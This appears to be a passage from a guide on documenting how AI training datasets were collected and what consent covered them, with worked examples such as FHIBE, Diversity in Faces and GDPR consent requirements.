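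MLCommons' example for DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, includes several of these facts. The people who wrote the conversations were told to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable answer within five turns. The team recruited 123 raters for one part of the dataset and removed 19 of them, about 15%, for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This rule may have excluded some honest but quick raters, but readers at least know how many people it removed. The example doesn't name the chatbot, so readers can't tell how closely its answers resemble those of current systems.

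### Web crawling and APIs

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves them. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training data, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. For data that a company crawled itself, the Commission asks for:

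- the crawler's name and purpose
- how it treated paywalls, captchas and robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages that crawlers should avoid
- the first and last month of collection
- the kinds of site it visited
- the domains that supplied the most content

The form is a good start for any crawl, but it has no line for the seed list (the addresses where the crawler began) or for the filters used to select which text to keep. Researchers need both to repeat the crawl. If the data came through an API, an interface that programs use to request data from a service, the entry should give the API's version, the exact query and the type of account, because a free account may return fewer results than a paid one.

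StopCheck's last part consists of posts from a local web forum. "Online comments about bus stops" would be useless. This is usable:

> StopCheckBot 1.2 crawled one forum from 2 to 4 June 2025, starting from the 12 index pages in seeds.txt and following links within the forum only. It obeyed the robots.txt file of 2 June (copy attached) and did not log in. It requested 8,310 pages, of which 408 returned errors. We kept the 5,116 posts that contain "bus stop" or "shelter". These posts date from 2009 to 2025.

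A reader can run the crawl again and compare the results. The creation dates show that some complaints will concern shelters the council has since replaced, and the filter suggests that a few of the posts are about dog shelters. The attached robots.txt file also preserves some evidence of whether the forum's owners objected to the crawl.

### Product logs

Many products record what people do with them, and companies often train models on these logs. An entry should give the product and its version, the countries and devices covered, the share of users in the sample, and what happened to users who had switched logging off. It should also define each logged event. For example, if an app's developers change the period of inactivity that ends a "session" from 30 minutes to 15, the number of sessions will rise even if people use the app exactly as before.

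Logs keep growing, so Microsoft asks how often the dataset is refreshed, who controls access to the sources, and how long that access will last. Someone also has to extract the data from a larger system, and for clinical text, Imanov and colleagues require a record of the source system, the query, the time it ran, the filters, and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does, so a colleague can use it two years later to confirm that they have the same extract. The same list would work just as well for data from an online shop.

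### Purchased and digitised material

For purchased data, the buyer should record the vendor, the product name and version, the delivery date, and any selection the buyer made from the vendor's catalogue. The buyer should also include the vendor's description of the instrument and the sampling frame, and attribute it to the vendor.

If a team digitises books, tapes or photographs itself, the physical collection is the sampling frame. The entry should identify the archive and shelf marks, the scanner and its resolution, and the software that turned images into text, including its version and its error rate on a hand-checked sample. Torn and missing pages count as failures, and the date of creation is the date of the original page.

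### Generation by a model

When a model produced the data, readers need to know the model's exact version, the date, the full prompts, the settings, any existing data the prompts drew on, and how many outputs the team threw away and why. "Seed" can mean either the starting examples given to a model or the number that initialises a random process, so it's best to write out which one is meant. NeurIPS's hosting guidelines ask for the seeds or prompts used "or the synthetic data generator used", which taken literally would let a publisher name the model and leave out the prompt. Two teams can get very different data from the same model, so the entry should include both the model and the prompts.

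The UK Data Service's *Minimal documentation standard for synthetic data collections* (2024) requires creators to put the word "synthetic" in the dataset's title, record the random seeds, give steps for reproducing the data, and describe any check that the generated records don't match real ones. The last requirement is important for data modelled on patients or taxpayers, because a generator can reproduce a real person's record.

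Arda and colleagues document their own methods well. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 over all 602 papers with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at 0, and printed the prompt in an appendix. They chose this model after trying it and two others on ten papers. At least three people then rated each answer for 102 of the papers, and 83.4% of the ratings were "correct". Readers can use this to judge whether the unchecked answers for the other 500 papers are good enough for their purpose. Repeating the work may still not produce identical answers. Lahlou and colleagues point out that models keep changing and have a random element, and conclude that researchers must document them exactly even though exact reproduction is impossible. The team should therefore keep the original outputs too.

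### Croissant's list of collection types

Croissant has a field for the type of collection, and MLCommons recommends sixteen values for it. The specification doesn't define or group them, so the grouping below is only a rough guide.

| What happened | Recommended values |
|---|---|
| People answered questions or gave opinions | Surveys; Focus groups; Self-reporting; Customer feedback data |
| Someone measured or observed something | Direct measurement; Physical data collection; Passive Data Collection; Experiments |
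| People or programs gathered digital material | Web Scraping; Web API; User-generated content data; Software Collection |
| Someone reused or selected existing material | Secondary Data analysis; Document analysis; Manual Human Curator |
| Anything else | Others |

The values overlap, since a scraped forum post is also user-generated content, but this does little harm because publishers can enter several values. It is more of a problem that no value covers data generated by a model, so a publisher has to choose "Others" or interpret "Software Collection" loosely. NeurIPS avoids this with a separate yes/no field for synthetic data.

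MLCommons illustrates the vocabulary with a dataset of satellite images of burned land in the United States. The example's collection-type field contains "The dataset comprises 804 512x512 scenes", followed by the number of colour bands in each image. This describes the images but doesn't explain how they were collected.

The dataset's makers, Phillips, Roy and colleagues (2023), had supplied the right information in *Dataset Card for HLS Burn Scar Scenes*. Under "Dataset Creation", they explain that they matched existing satellite imagery with official maps of burn scars, cut out a square with the scar in the centre, and removed cloudy or incomplete images by hand. MLCommons copied this account correctly into the general description of the collection process. Based on this account, "Secondary Data analysis" and "Manual Human Curator" would have been reasonable types. "Direct measurement"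 would not have fit, because it describes what the satellites did for an earlier dataset.

The mistake was possible because the field accepts any text and the sixteen values are only recommendations. Software that checks whether the field contains text will accept the entry, but a search for datasets by collection type will miss it. MLCommons' other examples have similar mistakes. The type field for DICES also holds a description of the contents. The example for ROOTS, a multilingual text collection, has "Manual Human Curation" instead of the listed value "Manual Human Curator", so an exact search would miss it. Its biases field repeats the paragraph about safety raters from the DICES example word for word.

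These illustrations come from a first version and aren't enough to judge the whole format. But if the people who designed the vocabulary can misfill it, other users are likely to as well. Free text is also hard for human checkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Arda and colleagues found that their raters reached 0.96 on a yes/no field about whether a dataset is continually updated, but only 0.46 on the free-text field for preprocessing. A closed list for the type, with a free-text box beside it for the explanation, would prevent most of these errors.

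### Datasets that mix methods

A single list of methods for a whole dataset doesn't show which method produced which part. The ROOTS example lists four collection types. According to its description, 62% of the data by bytes came from sources that volunteers chose and documented, and the rest came from a web crawl, but the example doesn't link the four types to either part. Someone who wants to avoid scraped text can't be sure that the 62% contains none.

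The remedy is a separate entry for each part, with its own instrument, dates and failures. StopCheck would have three entries, plus a sentence explaining that the interviewers worked at 40 of the photographed stops, because users will want to link the interviews to the photographs. If the council later merges everything into one table, it should keep a column that shows which part each row came from. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets publishers attach provenance to a file, a table, a column or a single value. So if people took the photographs and a model wrote the captions, publishers can credit the captions column to the model. Recording provenance for single values is worth the trouble only where it differs from one value to the next, as when a different person labelled each image.

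### How much detail is enough

At a minimum, documentation should follow Microsoft's advice to write for a stranger. Gebru and colleagues go further and want researchers to be able to reconstruct the dataset without access to it. That is realistic for a crawl or a set of generated texts, which are produced mainly by following instructions that can be written down, but not for footage of a street recorded last year. For data that can't be reconstructed, a practical rule is to include a fact if a different answer would change what a reader does with the data, and to move long material, such as a full interview guide, into an attached file.

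Companies often object that details of collection are trade secrets, so the Commission varied the required detail by source. A company must list the top 10% of domains by amount of scraped content, with a lower requirement for small firms. For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to disclose that it has such agreements and whether they cover text, images or something else. It doesn't have to reveal the mix of sources, and it reports the total size only in broad bands. The middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. The Commission also recommends, but doesn't require, that companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a domain missing from the list.

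Open Future (2024), a European think tank, argued before the template came out that trade secrets should not be a blanket justification for withholding information about training data. That seems right for most of a collection record. A rival gains little from learning which months a crawler ran or what a questionnaire contained. The proportions of a training mix and the thresholds of a quality filter are more plausible secrets, but a publisher can withhold those and still fill in the rest of the entry. The UK Data Service takes this approach to computer code, asking creators who can't share theirs to explain why.

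An exact place and time can identify a person even when the data has no names. MLCommons notes that makers of crop-yield datasets often give only approximate farm locations to protect privacy, which can make predictions inaccurate. The solution is to state the approximation, for example "locations rounded to the nearest 5 km", so that users know how far to trust them. NeurIPS asks authors to describe such measures and any remaining risk. For hospital notes, Imanov and colleagues propose releasing the processing logs, hashes and summary statistics while keeping the notes private. Outsiders can then check the process, but someone should read the logged queries before the release in case they contain patients' names or numbers.

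Security usually requires withholding only a few lines of the record. A crawler's configuration file may contain passwords, and a map of working sensors makes them easier to tamper with. The collector can keep a complete internal record and publish a copy with the same headings, marking each omission with a short note such as "Sensor positions withheld for security; auditors can inspect them on request."

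## Recording consent that was obtained

The StopCheck survey entry gives the number of passengers who refused to answer. For people who take part, the record needs to show what they agreed to, because "participants consented" can refer to two separate agreements. One is consent to take part in research, which protects a person's dignity and integrity. It has long been the norm in medicine and is now common in other fields. The other is consent to the use of personal data, which is a legal basis under the GDPR.

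The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's national privacy regulators. In draft guidelines on scientific research, the EDPB (2026) warns that agreeing to join a study does not always meet the GDPR's conditions for consent. A hospital might ask patients to agree to a study but rely on another legal basis, such as public interest, to use their data. The record should therefore state whether people agreed to join the study, to the use of their data, or to both. One form can cover both, as long as people can clearly tell the requests apart.

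### What makes consent valid

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. The controller must also be able to prove that consent was given, and the person must be able to withdraw it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explains what each condition means in practice.

Consent is informed only if people know at least who the controller is, what each use is for, what types of data it involves, and that they can withdraw. The form should also name any other controller that will rely on the same consent. This is difficult for a public dataset because nobody knows in advance who will download it. A company the form did not name may need its own legal basis, even if participants agreed to "sharing with third parties".

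Consent is *specific* if people can accept one purpose and refuse another. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that asks customers for a single consent both to email them and to share their details with other companies in its group, which makes the consent invalid. A single box for "research and product development" on a dataset's consent form has the same defect.

People give consent *freely* if they can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. Employees can rarely refuse their employer without some fear of the consequences, so a company that records its own staff to train a speech model will struggle to rely on their consent. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB also considers consent more doubtful if payment would be a significant part of someone's regular income, though it accepts payments that cover lost earnings.

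*Unambiguous* consent requires a deliberate act, such as signing a form or clicking a button. Controllers that rely on consent for sensitive data, such as health records, need an explicit statement of agreement. The statement "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" is not enough, because a person can understand this without agreeing to it.

The controller must be able to prove that consent was given. For consent given online, the EDPB suggests keeping details of the session, a description of the consent procedure at the time, and a copy of the text the person saw. It does not accept a general assurance that the website was set up correctly.

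Finally, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A music festival fails this test if ticket buyers can agree to marketing with one click but have to phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw.

These conditions determine what the record should contain:

| Fact | What to record | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and version | The full form and notice as people saw them, with a version number | Informed, provable |
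| Language | Each language version, and who translated it | Informed |
| Date | When each person agreed, and when the consent expires, if it does | Provable |
| Method | Signature, click or recorded speech | Unambiguous |
| Who agreed | Data subject, guardian, uploader or bystander | Provable |
| Permitted uses | A separate yes or no for research, commercial training, biometrics and sharing | Specific |
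| Organisations | The controller and any others named on the form | Informed |
| Payment and pressure | The sum per person, any ties to the collector, and what happened to people who refused | Freely given |
| Withdrawal | How to withdraw, any deadline, the effect, and the number of people who have done so | Withdrawable |

It is easy to record incorrectly who agreed. Suppose a father uploads a photograph of himself, his daughter and a neighbour at the daughter's birthday party to an app that collects training data. He can agree for himself and, as her guardian, for his daughter, but not for the neighbour. (For online services offered directly to children, the GDPR requires a parent's consent or authorisation below the age of 16, which countries may lower to 13.) "All users consented" would be true of this picture, but the record should show that the father agreed in person, the daughter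 agreed through her guardian, and the neighbour did not agree.

### When "consent: yes" covers 18.8% of participants

Suppose a university publishes voice recordings of 5,000 people. Of these, 4,000 signed form A, which allows only research, and 1,000 signed form B, which also allows commercial training by named companies. Later, 60 of the people who signed form B withdrew. The only entry about consent on the download page is "Consent: yes", which doesn't show what each form allows, who signed which one, or who withdrew.

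| | Signed | Withdrew | Available for research | Available for commercial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Form B | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 940 |
| Total | 5,000 | 60 | 4,940 | 940 |

A commercial developer on the list may rely on the consent of 940 of the 5,000 people who signed (18.8%). The download page looked complete, and it was accurate in that all 5,000 had given some form of consent.

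Publishing the table would alert the developer to the problem, but to pick out the 940 people, the developer also needs a column in the dataset that gives each speaker's form version and current status. Without that column, it can't tell the groups apart, and the only safe choice is to use none of the recordings. The developer may use a recorded conversation only if every speaker in it is among the 940.

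### The structure of ISO/IEC TS 27560

ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023, an international technical specification, sets out a machine-readable structure for a consent record. *Consent Records and Receipts as per ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 using DPV* (Pandit, Krog and Lindquist, 2024) explains its four sections and how to use them under the GDPR. The last column of the table shows what the university might enter for one of the 60 people who withdrew.

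| Section | Main mandatory fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Version of the structure, record ID, data subject ID | Record 2217, participant 0417 |
| Processing | Notice, language, purpose, types of data, controllers, storage location, retention period, jurisdiction, recipients, withdrawal method | Form B version 2, in English; voice recordings; research and commercial training; withdrawal by email or web form |
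| Parties | ID, name, address, contact details and type of each organisation | The university and the named companies |
| Events | Time, period of validity, who acted, type of consent, state of consent | Given on 12 March 2026; withdrawn on 3 June 2026 |

The events section is the most useful part for datasets. It records consent as a series of dated events, so a withdrawal does not overwrite the original agreement. Anyone with access can work out whether participant 0417's consent was in force on the day a developer trained a model. Each event also identifies who acted, so the university can enter a parent there and the child in the header.

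A complete ISO record can still lack information that the GDPR requires. According to Pandit and colleagues, the legal basis, the source of the data and the person's rights are optional in the specification but mandatory under the GDPR. Their list of fields doesn't include one for payment, so a publisher would have to add it.

The specification also covers *consent receipts*, which are copies of this information for the person who consented. A receipt only has to contain an identifier and the version of the structure, so a publisher could comply without telling people what they agreed to. Pandit and colleagues treat the receipt as a full copy of the record, which is better because participants can then cite it if a dispute arises years later.

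### Publishing proof without exposing participants

Signed forms carry names and signatures, so a publisher should keep them private and release other evidence:

- a blank copy of every version of the form, in every language
- the number of people who signed each version, and the number who have withdrawn
- a column in the dataset that gives the form version for each person, under an ID that the publisher uses nowhere else
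- the result of an outside check, in which someone independent compares a random sample of signed forms with that column

Even these details can identify people. If only two participants signed the Welsh form, a count by language makes them much easier to identify, so it is better to merge small groups and to publish the month of signing rather than the day. Anyone who has kept two releases of a dataset can also compare them to see who withdrew. A publisher can't prevent this, but it can avoid publishing a list of removed IDs, which would make the comparison easier.

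The private file should be small too. The EDPB wants controllers to keep enough information to link a person's consent to the use of their data, but no more. Once the use ends, they may keep the proof only as long as they need it for a legal obligation or claim.

### FHIBE, a dataset built around consent

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from photographs of people who had all agreed to appear in it. Developers use it to test whether computer vision models work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets and found a mention of consent for only four. The makers of one of these, Dollar Street, explained how they obtained consent but did not state AI development as a purpose.

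FHIBE contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. About 45% of the images come from Africa, 41% from Asia and Oceania, and 4% from Europe. Commercial data vendors recruited the participants, who were all adults, and let them submit pictures they had already taken. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states, including Illinois and Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data.

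*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes how people consented to be in the dataset and how their data may be used. Before signing up, they received a notice that covered the project's goal, the pay range, the public release of their images, and risks such as deepfakes. They then signed a form that allowed Sony to share their images and biometric information and to transfer the data to the United States. Users of the dataset may test models with it and develop tools against bias, but may not train other AI systems on it, try to identify anyone, or use it to evaluate emotion recognition or tools for law enforcement. Sony will keep a person's data for at most 20 years.

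The datasheet summarises the consent terms, although Gebru and colleagues had asked for the exact wording. All the project materials were in English, and participants had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly, such as picking a synonym for "significant". Someone could pass this vocabulary test without understanding a clause on biometric data. The EDPB describes a more direct check, in which a company shows its consent text to panels of customers, asks what they understood, and revises it until they find it clear.

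**Payment.** Sony required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to people in the images was twelve times that minimum. Nearly three quarters of the images come from lower-middle-income economies, so the EDPB's concern about large payments is relevant. But nobody could submit more than ten images, and a high rate for an hour's work puts less pressure on people than a month's wages would. The total paid to each person would be a better measure of that pressure than the multiple of the minimum wage. Sony also told vendors not to pay people for recruiting friends and not to help anyone through the sign-up, in case participants felt rushed through the consent form.

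**Bystanders.** A second person could appear in a picture if they signed a form too. The team used an image-generating model to paint over everyone else, along with details such as licence plates, and then checked each picture by hand. They did this rather than rely on blurring faces because a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone. About 10% of the images needed these changes, which did not significantly affect the scores of the models the team tested.

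Vendors had to supply a signed consent form for every person and a copyright agreement for every image. They delivered 28,703 images, and 21,835 passed Sony's initial quality checks. The team then had to discard 5,855 of those, more than a quarter, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. A publisher that accepts a vendor's assurance of consent without checking the forms may therefore be wrong about a large part of its dataset.

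A valid consent form can also come from someone other than the person pictured. Xiang and colleagues found signs that some people had submitted pictures of others, perhaps taken from the web, and removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining participants and found 14 online. The team removed all 14, though some may have been genuine participants who had posted their own pictures. If the rate was similar among the people they did not search for, several dozen doubtful cases remained. The team suspects that fair pay contributed to the problem by giving people a reason to cheat.

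FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per published image, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. At $10.75 each, as many images as LAION-5B links to would cost about $63 billion. FHIBE's images are also less varied than those in scraped datasets, with people mostly close to the camera and in the centre. FHIBE shows that careful consent is affordable for a test set of ten thousand images, but it doesn't offer a way to collect the billions that developers use to train image generators. Xiang and colleagues call for research into methods that scale.

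### What withdrawal can achieve

When someone withdraws consent under the GDPR, the controller must stop using their data, and must delete it unless another legal basis justifies keeping it. Anything the controller lawfully did with the data before the withdrawal remains lawful. The controller can't wait for someone to withdraw and then quietly switch to a different basis.

FHIBE's participants can withdraw by email or through the project's website, for any reason, and keep their payment. Sony confirms the person's identity, aims to complete the request within 30 days, and releases a new version of the dataset without their images, replacing them with pictures of someone similar if possible. It then emails all registered users telling them to delete the old version, as the terms of use require. Sony has these addresses because users must give a name, an organisation and a purpose to download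 the dataset. DukeMTMC's creators, by contrast, withdrew their dataset without telling users to stop using it.

However, Sony can't see whether users delete their copies. Participants also had to accept that withdrawal would not affect publications, software or other technology that third parties had already derived from their data. This matters less for FHIBE than for most datasets because it is mainly used for testing. An old test score may depend slightly on a picture of someone who has since withdrawn, but no product needs that picture to work.

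Deleting a photograph from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. The developer would have to retrain the model without the photograph, and is unlikely to do so for one person if training was expensive. Clarifai deleted whole models along with the OkCupid photographs, but only after the FTC became involved.

Withdrawal is therefore most effective before anyone has copied the data or trained on it, and the consent form should make this clear. A form could state: "If you withdraw before 1 March 2027, we will not train on your recordings. After that date, we will remove them from the dataset and from future training, but models we have already trained will stay as they are." Developers can help by checking for a new release of the dataset before every training run. In the example of the 5,000 voices, a company that downloaded the data early and never checked again would still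 be training on recordings of the 60 people who withdrew.

### Broad, specific and renewable consent

If a consent form allows "future AI research and development", the publisher never has to ask participants again. Such *broad consent* has reasonable arguments behind it. Researchers often can't predict which questions their data will help answer, and tracing thousands of people years later is slow and expensive. Those who reply may differ from those who don't, which would skew the dataset. The publisher would also have to store everyone's contact details in the meantime, at some risk to their privacy.

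The objection is that people can't weigh a use nobody has thought of yet. Someone who donated photographs to "computer vision research" in 2012 probably pictured software that recognises objects, and had no way to consider image generators that could imitate their face.

In its 2026 draft, the EDPB accepts broad consent for a defined area of scientific research, such as oncology or criminology, but not for "scientific research" in general. To make up for the missing detail, it wants controllers to publish information about each new project so that people can decide whether to withdraw, and to consider independent oversight or an expiry date. If a project falls outside the area or would surprise participants, the controller should ask them for consent again. The EDPB says that *dynamic consent*, where people decide on each project as it comes up, is often appropriate when researchers are in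 regular contact with participants.

One of the EDPB's examples combines broad consent with renewal. A network of university hospitals asks patients to allow research in a range of named medical fields. An ethics committee reviews every project, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about the projects. After five years, the hospitals stop adding new data about a patient unless the patient agrees to another five. They may keep using the older data for a longer, specified period, so a record should list the end of collection and the end of use separately, because "five years" alone would be misleading.

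"Future AI development" would fail the EDPB's test because it names a technology rather than an area of research. Much AI development would also not count as research under the EDPB's criteria, which include features such as a systematic method, ethical standards, independent researchers and results that others can verify. A start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university and publishes its findings would qualify, but a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to plan its marketing would not. A company training a commercial product should therefore assume that it needs specific consent or another legal basis.

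For most AI datasets, the best compromise is probably a form with a separate choice for each foreseeable type of use, a list of uses that the publisher rules out, and an expiry date. Participants can then refuse commercial training without refusing medical research, and the publisher needs to contact them again only for a new type of use. FHIBE is similar in that anyone may apply to use it, but only for a narrow set of purposes.

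The legal definition of "research" may still change. The EDPB's consultation on its draft closed in June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) explains that the European Commission has separately proposed defining scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. In late November 2026, negotiations between the EU's lawmakers had not begun, and Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* called for a definition based on research methods rather than expected contribution to innovation. Until this is settled, a publisher that relies on broad consent should describe the permitted research in full on the form and in the record, because the word "research" alone may come to cover more or less than participants had in mind.

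## Recording data gathered without individual consent

Sony could match every person in FHIBE to a signed consent form, but developers who take data from the web usually ask nobody for consent. Where the record should describe consent, some instead cite a licence, a site's terms of service, the fact that the material was public, or the fact that no one had objected. Each of these should be recorded separately because each can affect what the law allows, but none of them is consent from the people the data is about.

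### Four substitutes for consent

| Recorded as consent | Who gave the permission | For what | Whom it does not bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | The rights holder, often the photographer or writer | Reusing the work on the licence's conditions | People shown or described in the work |
| Terms of service | The account holder, to the site's operator | What the terms in force at the time allow | Anyone without an account who appears in the content |
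| Public availability | Nobody | Nothing | Authors, people pictured, site owners |
| No opt-out signal | Nobody | Nothing | The same people, including those who never knew they could object |

Creative Commons is a non-profit that publishes standard licences, which authors use to let anyone reuse their work on conditions such as giving credit. Its March 2019 statement, *Use and Fair Use*, explains that the licences exist to unlock copyright, which "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". According to Open Future's *AI Commons report* (2023), users of MegaFace, a set of Flickr photographs for testing face recognition, do not seem to have broken the licences, but the people in the photographs had not consented. Open Future's *Adam Harvey on CC licensing of AI training datasets* describes a "free and legal for all" attitude that often ignores the licences' conditions. A record should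 therefore give the licence of each item and explain how the publisher meets its terms.

Terms of service are an agreement between a site and its users. They may let the operator reuse what users post, but that permission does not extend to an outside crawler unless the terms say so. Even for the operator, the terms are weak evidence of consent under the GDPR, because the EDPB's 2020 guidelines presume that consent is not freely given if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms.

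The fact that anyone can see personal data doesn't mean that the people it describes agreed to its use, and the GDPR still applies to it. CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI* reports that David Shamma, who helped assemble a very large public set of Flickr photographs, told CNN that people expect others to use their pictures until someone shows them exactly how. A useful entry in a dataset's documentation would be "visible without an account on 3 June 2025", which a reader can't mistake for permission.

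Silence is not consent, though it is the most tempting substitute because it has legal effect in one area. The German copyright exception that covers commercial crawling applies only where there is no machine-readable objection, but that permission comes from the legislature and concerns copying. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft technical standard, assigns the value "unknown" to every use about which a site has stated no preference. It adds that a preference in robots.txt implies only that the server is its source. A collector who finds an open robots.txt on a photo-sharing site therefore learns nothing about the wishes of the photographers, let alone those of the people they photographed.

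### Diversity in Faces

IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset shows how a careful check of one permission can leave the others unchecked. The company released it in January 2019 because face-analysis software worked worse on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) wanted to give researchers better ways to measure how varied a set of faces is.

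The team started from YFCC-100M, a list of about 100 million items that Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, had published in 2014. They downloaded a photograph only if its link still worked and it had a Creative Commons licence, which was the only permission they checked when selecting photographs. They then used software to find the faces, and discarded any that were smaller than 50 by 50 pixels or turned away from the camera, along with blurred and black-and-white pictures. For each of the roughly 970,000 remaining faces, they computed ten sets of measurements, including distances between facial landmarks, skin colour, and predicted age and gender.

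Many of the photographers could license their copyright but could not supply consent from the people they photographed. *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) records that Tim Janecyk, who had 24 pictures in the dataset, photographed people on the streets of Chicago and did not know most of their names.

The photographers had not expected this use either. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, had uploaded a picture of a friend's family eating ice cream, with two toddlers in it. She told CNN that she would have felt differently "if anybody had asked at all". According to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), IBM answered the criticism by saying that the project was for research rather than commerce and aimed to make face recognition more accurate.

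IBM also promised that anyone in the dataset could opt out at any time. To do so, West had to email the company and authorise it to use her Flickr ID to find her pictures. IBM offered no way to check whether a picture was in the dataset, so people relied on a tool built by NBC News that searched by Flickr username. Because the opt-out was designed around the uploader, it did little for people pictured in someone else's photos. The toddlers' parents, for example, could have used the NBC tool only if they knew the username of whoever posted the picture.

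Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a written release before they collect data such as scans of face geometry. Starting in January 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM and four companies that had allegedly obtained it.

| Defendant | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IBM | A judge let six of eight claims proceed in 2020; the parties later agreed to end the case |
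| FaceFirst | The parties agreed to end the case |
| Microsoft | Won in 2022 |
| Amazon | Won in 2022 |
| Google | Won a dismissal in March 2024; settled in October 2025 after the plaintiffs amended their complaint |

IBM argued that the Illinois law excludes photographs, but the judge was not persuaded, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. Microsoft and Amazon won because the relevant events had not happened mainly in Illinois and because employees had not used the facial measurements or trained anything on the dataset, as Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains. The first Google ruling also concerned location, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database*. The terms of Google's later settlement are secret, according to Biometric Update's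 *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. These results do not establish that an open licence amounts to consent, because the defendants won on the location of events and their limited use of the data.

Microsoft's case also shows the problems that arise when recipients of a dataset keep poor records. A contractor and an intern each downloaded the dataset in February 2019, looked at some pictures and found them unsuitable. More than two years later, Microsoft could not establish where the contractor had stored his copy, and it had to correct its answer about whether the data had probably passed through Illinois. IBM's terms allowed only non-commercial research. The contractor was designing a test for face-recognition technology that Microsoft was thinking of buying, which seems to conflict with those terms, but IBM gave him access once he had filled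 in its questionnaire.

### What to write when nobody asked

If people did not consent to the use of their data, the consent entry should start with "no". For Diversity in Faces, it could have read, "No. We checked each photographer's licence but did not contact the people pictured." A blank or "not applicable" is misleading, because readers may conclude that the data contains no people.

The forum posts in StopCheck, the invented bus-stop dataset, need such an entry too:

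> We collected the posts without asking for consent from the people who wrote them or anyone they mention. Our legal basis is a task in the public interest (GDPR, Article 6(1)(e)), and our assessment of 20 May 2025 is attached. The site terms of 14 January 2025 (copy attached) do not mention crawling. The forum's moderators pinned our notice to the front page on 6 June 2025, but we did not write to members individually. We followed robots.txt as it stood on 2 June 2025, which had no rule naming StopCheckBot, and we did not look for other opt-out signals. By 1 December 2025, nine people had written to the address below to request removal, and we removed all 34 of their posts in version 1.1. Version 1.0 had 212 downloads, and we cannot contact those users.

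The date beside the opt-outs matters because permission on the web changes. If the forum bans crawlers in 2026, a reader can see that the council did not defy the ban, and can decide whether to honour it now. The remark that no rule named StopCheckBot is just as important, because hardly any site owners will have heard of the council's crawler, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that they consented.

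The number of removal requests is hard to interpret without knowing where the notice appeared. Nine requests after a notice on the front page suggest that some members saw it and that most did not mind or did not bother to ask. Zero requests after a notice on the council's own website would suggest only that nobody had read it. The last sentence of the entry is uncomfortable to publish, but without it people might assume that their posts had been removed everywhere.

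The council relies on a public-interest task as its legal basis because the GDPR does not let public authorities use legitimate interests, the more common basis, for their official work. A company that made the same crawl would probably have to rely on legitimate interests.

### Legitimate interests

Under the legitimate interest basis, a controller may use personal data without consent if it passes three tests. It must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override that interest. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) applies these tests to AI models.

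The first test is the easiest to pass. Fox Rothschild's *How Legitimate Is Your Interest When It Comes to Developing AI Models* (2024) lists the EDPB's conditions: the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant or fraud detection software can qualify. "Improving our future products" is probably too vague, and a reader can't apply the other two tests if the record gives only this purpose.

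Necessity depends on whether the developer could build the model without personal data, or with less of it. A company that wants to classify complaints about bus shelters needs the text of the posts, but it would struggle to justify keeping the usernames.

The third test weighs the likely effect on people against the developer's interest, considering what those people could reasonably expect. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* points out that it matters whether the controller has a direct relationship with them. For example, someone who posted on a bus forum in 2009 had no relationship with a model developer and no reason to expect one.

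A developer whose case looks weak at this stage can add *mitigating measures*, but these must go beyond what the law requires. The GDPR lets people object to a use based on legitimate interests for reasons connected with their own situation, so honouring such objections does not count. An opt-out that anyone can use from the start, without giving reasons, does count. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* also mentions emails and media campaigns to inform people. For scraped data, Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* includes leaving out sensitive sources and obeying robots.txt among the options. The record should list mitigating measures separately from legal requirements, or the developer will appear to have done more than it did.

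If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed personal data, deploying the model may also be unlawful unless it is properly anonymous, as SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* explains. A company that adopts someone else's model therefore has a reason to ask for the assessment.

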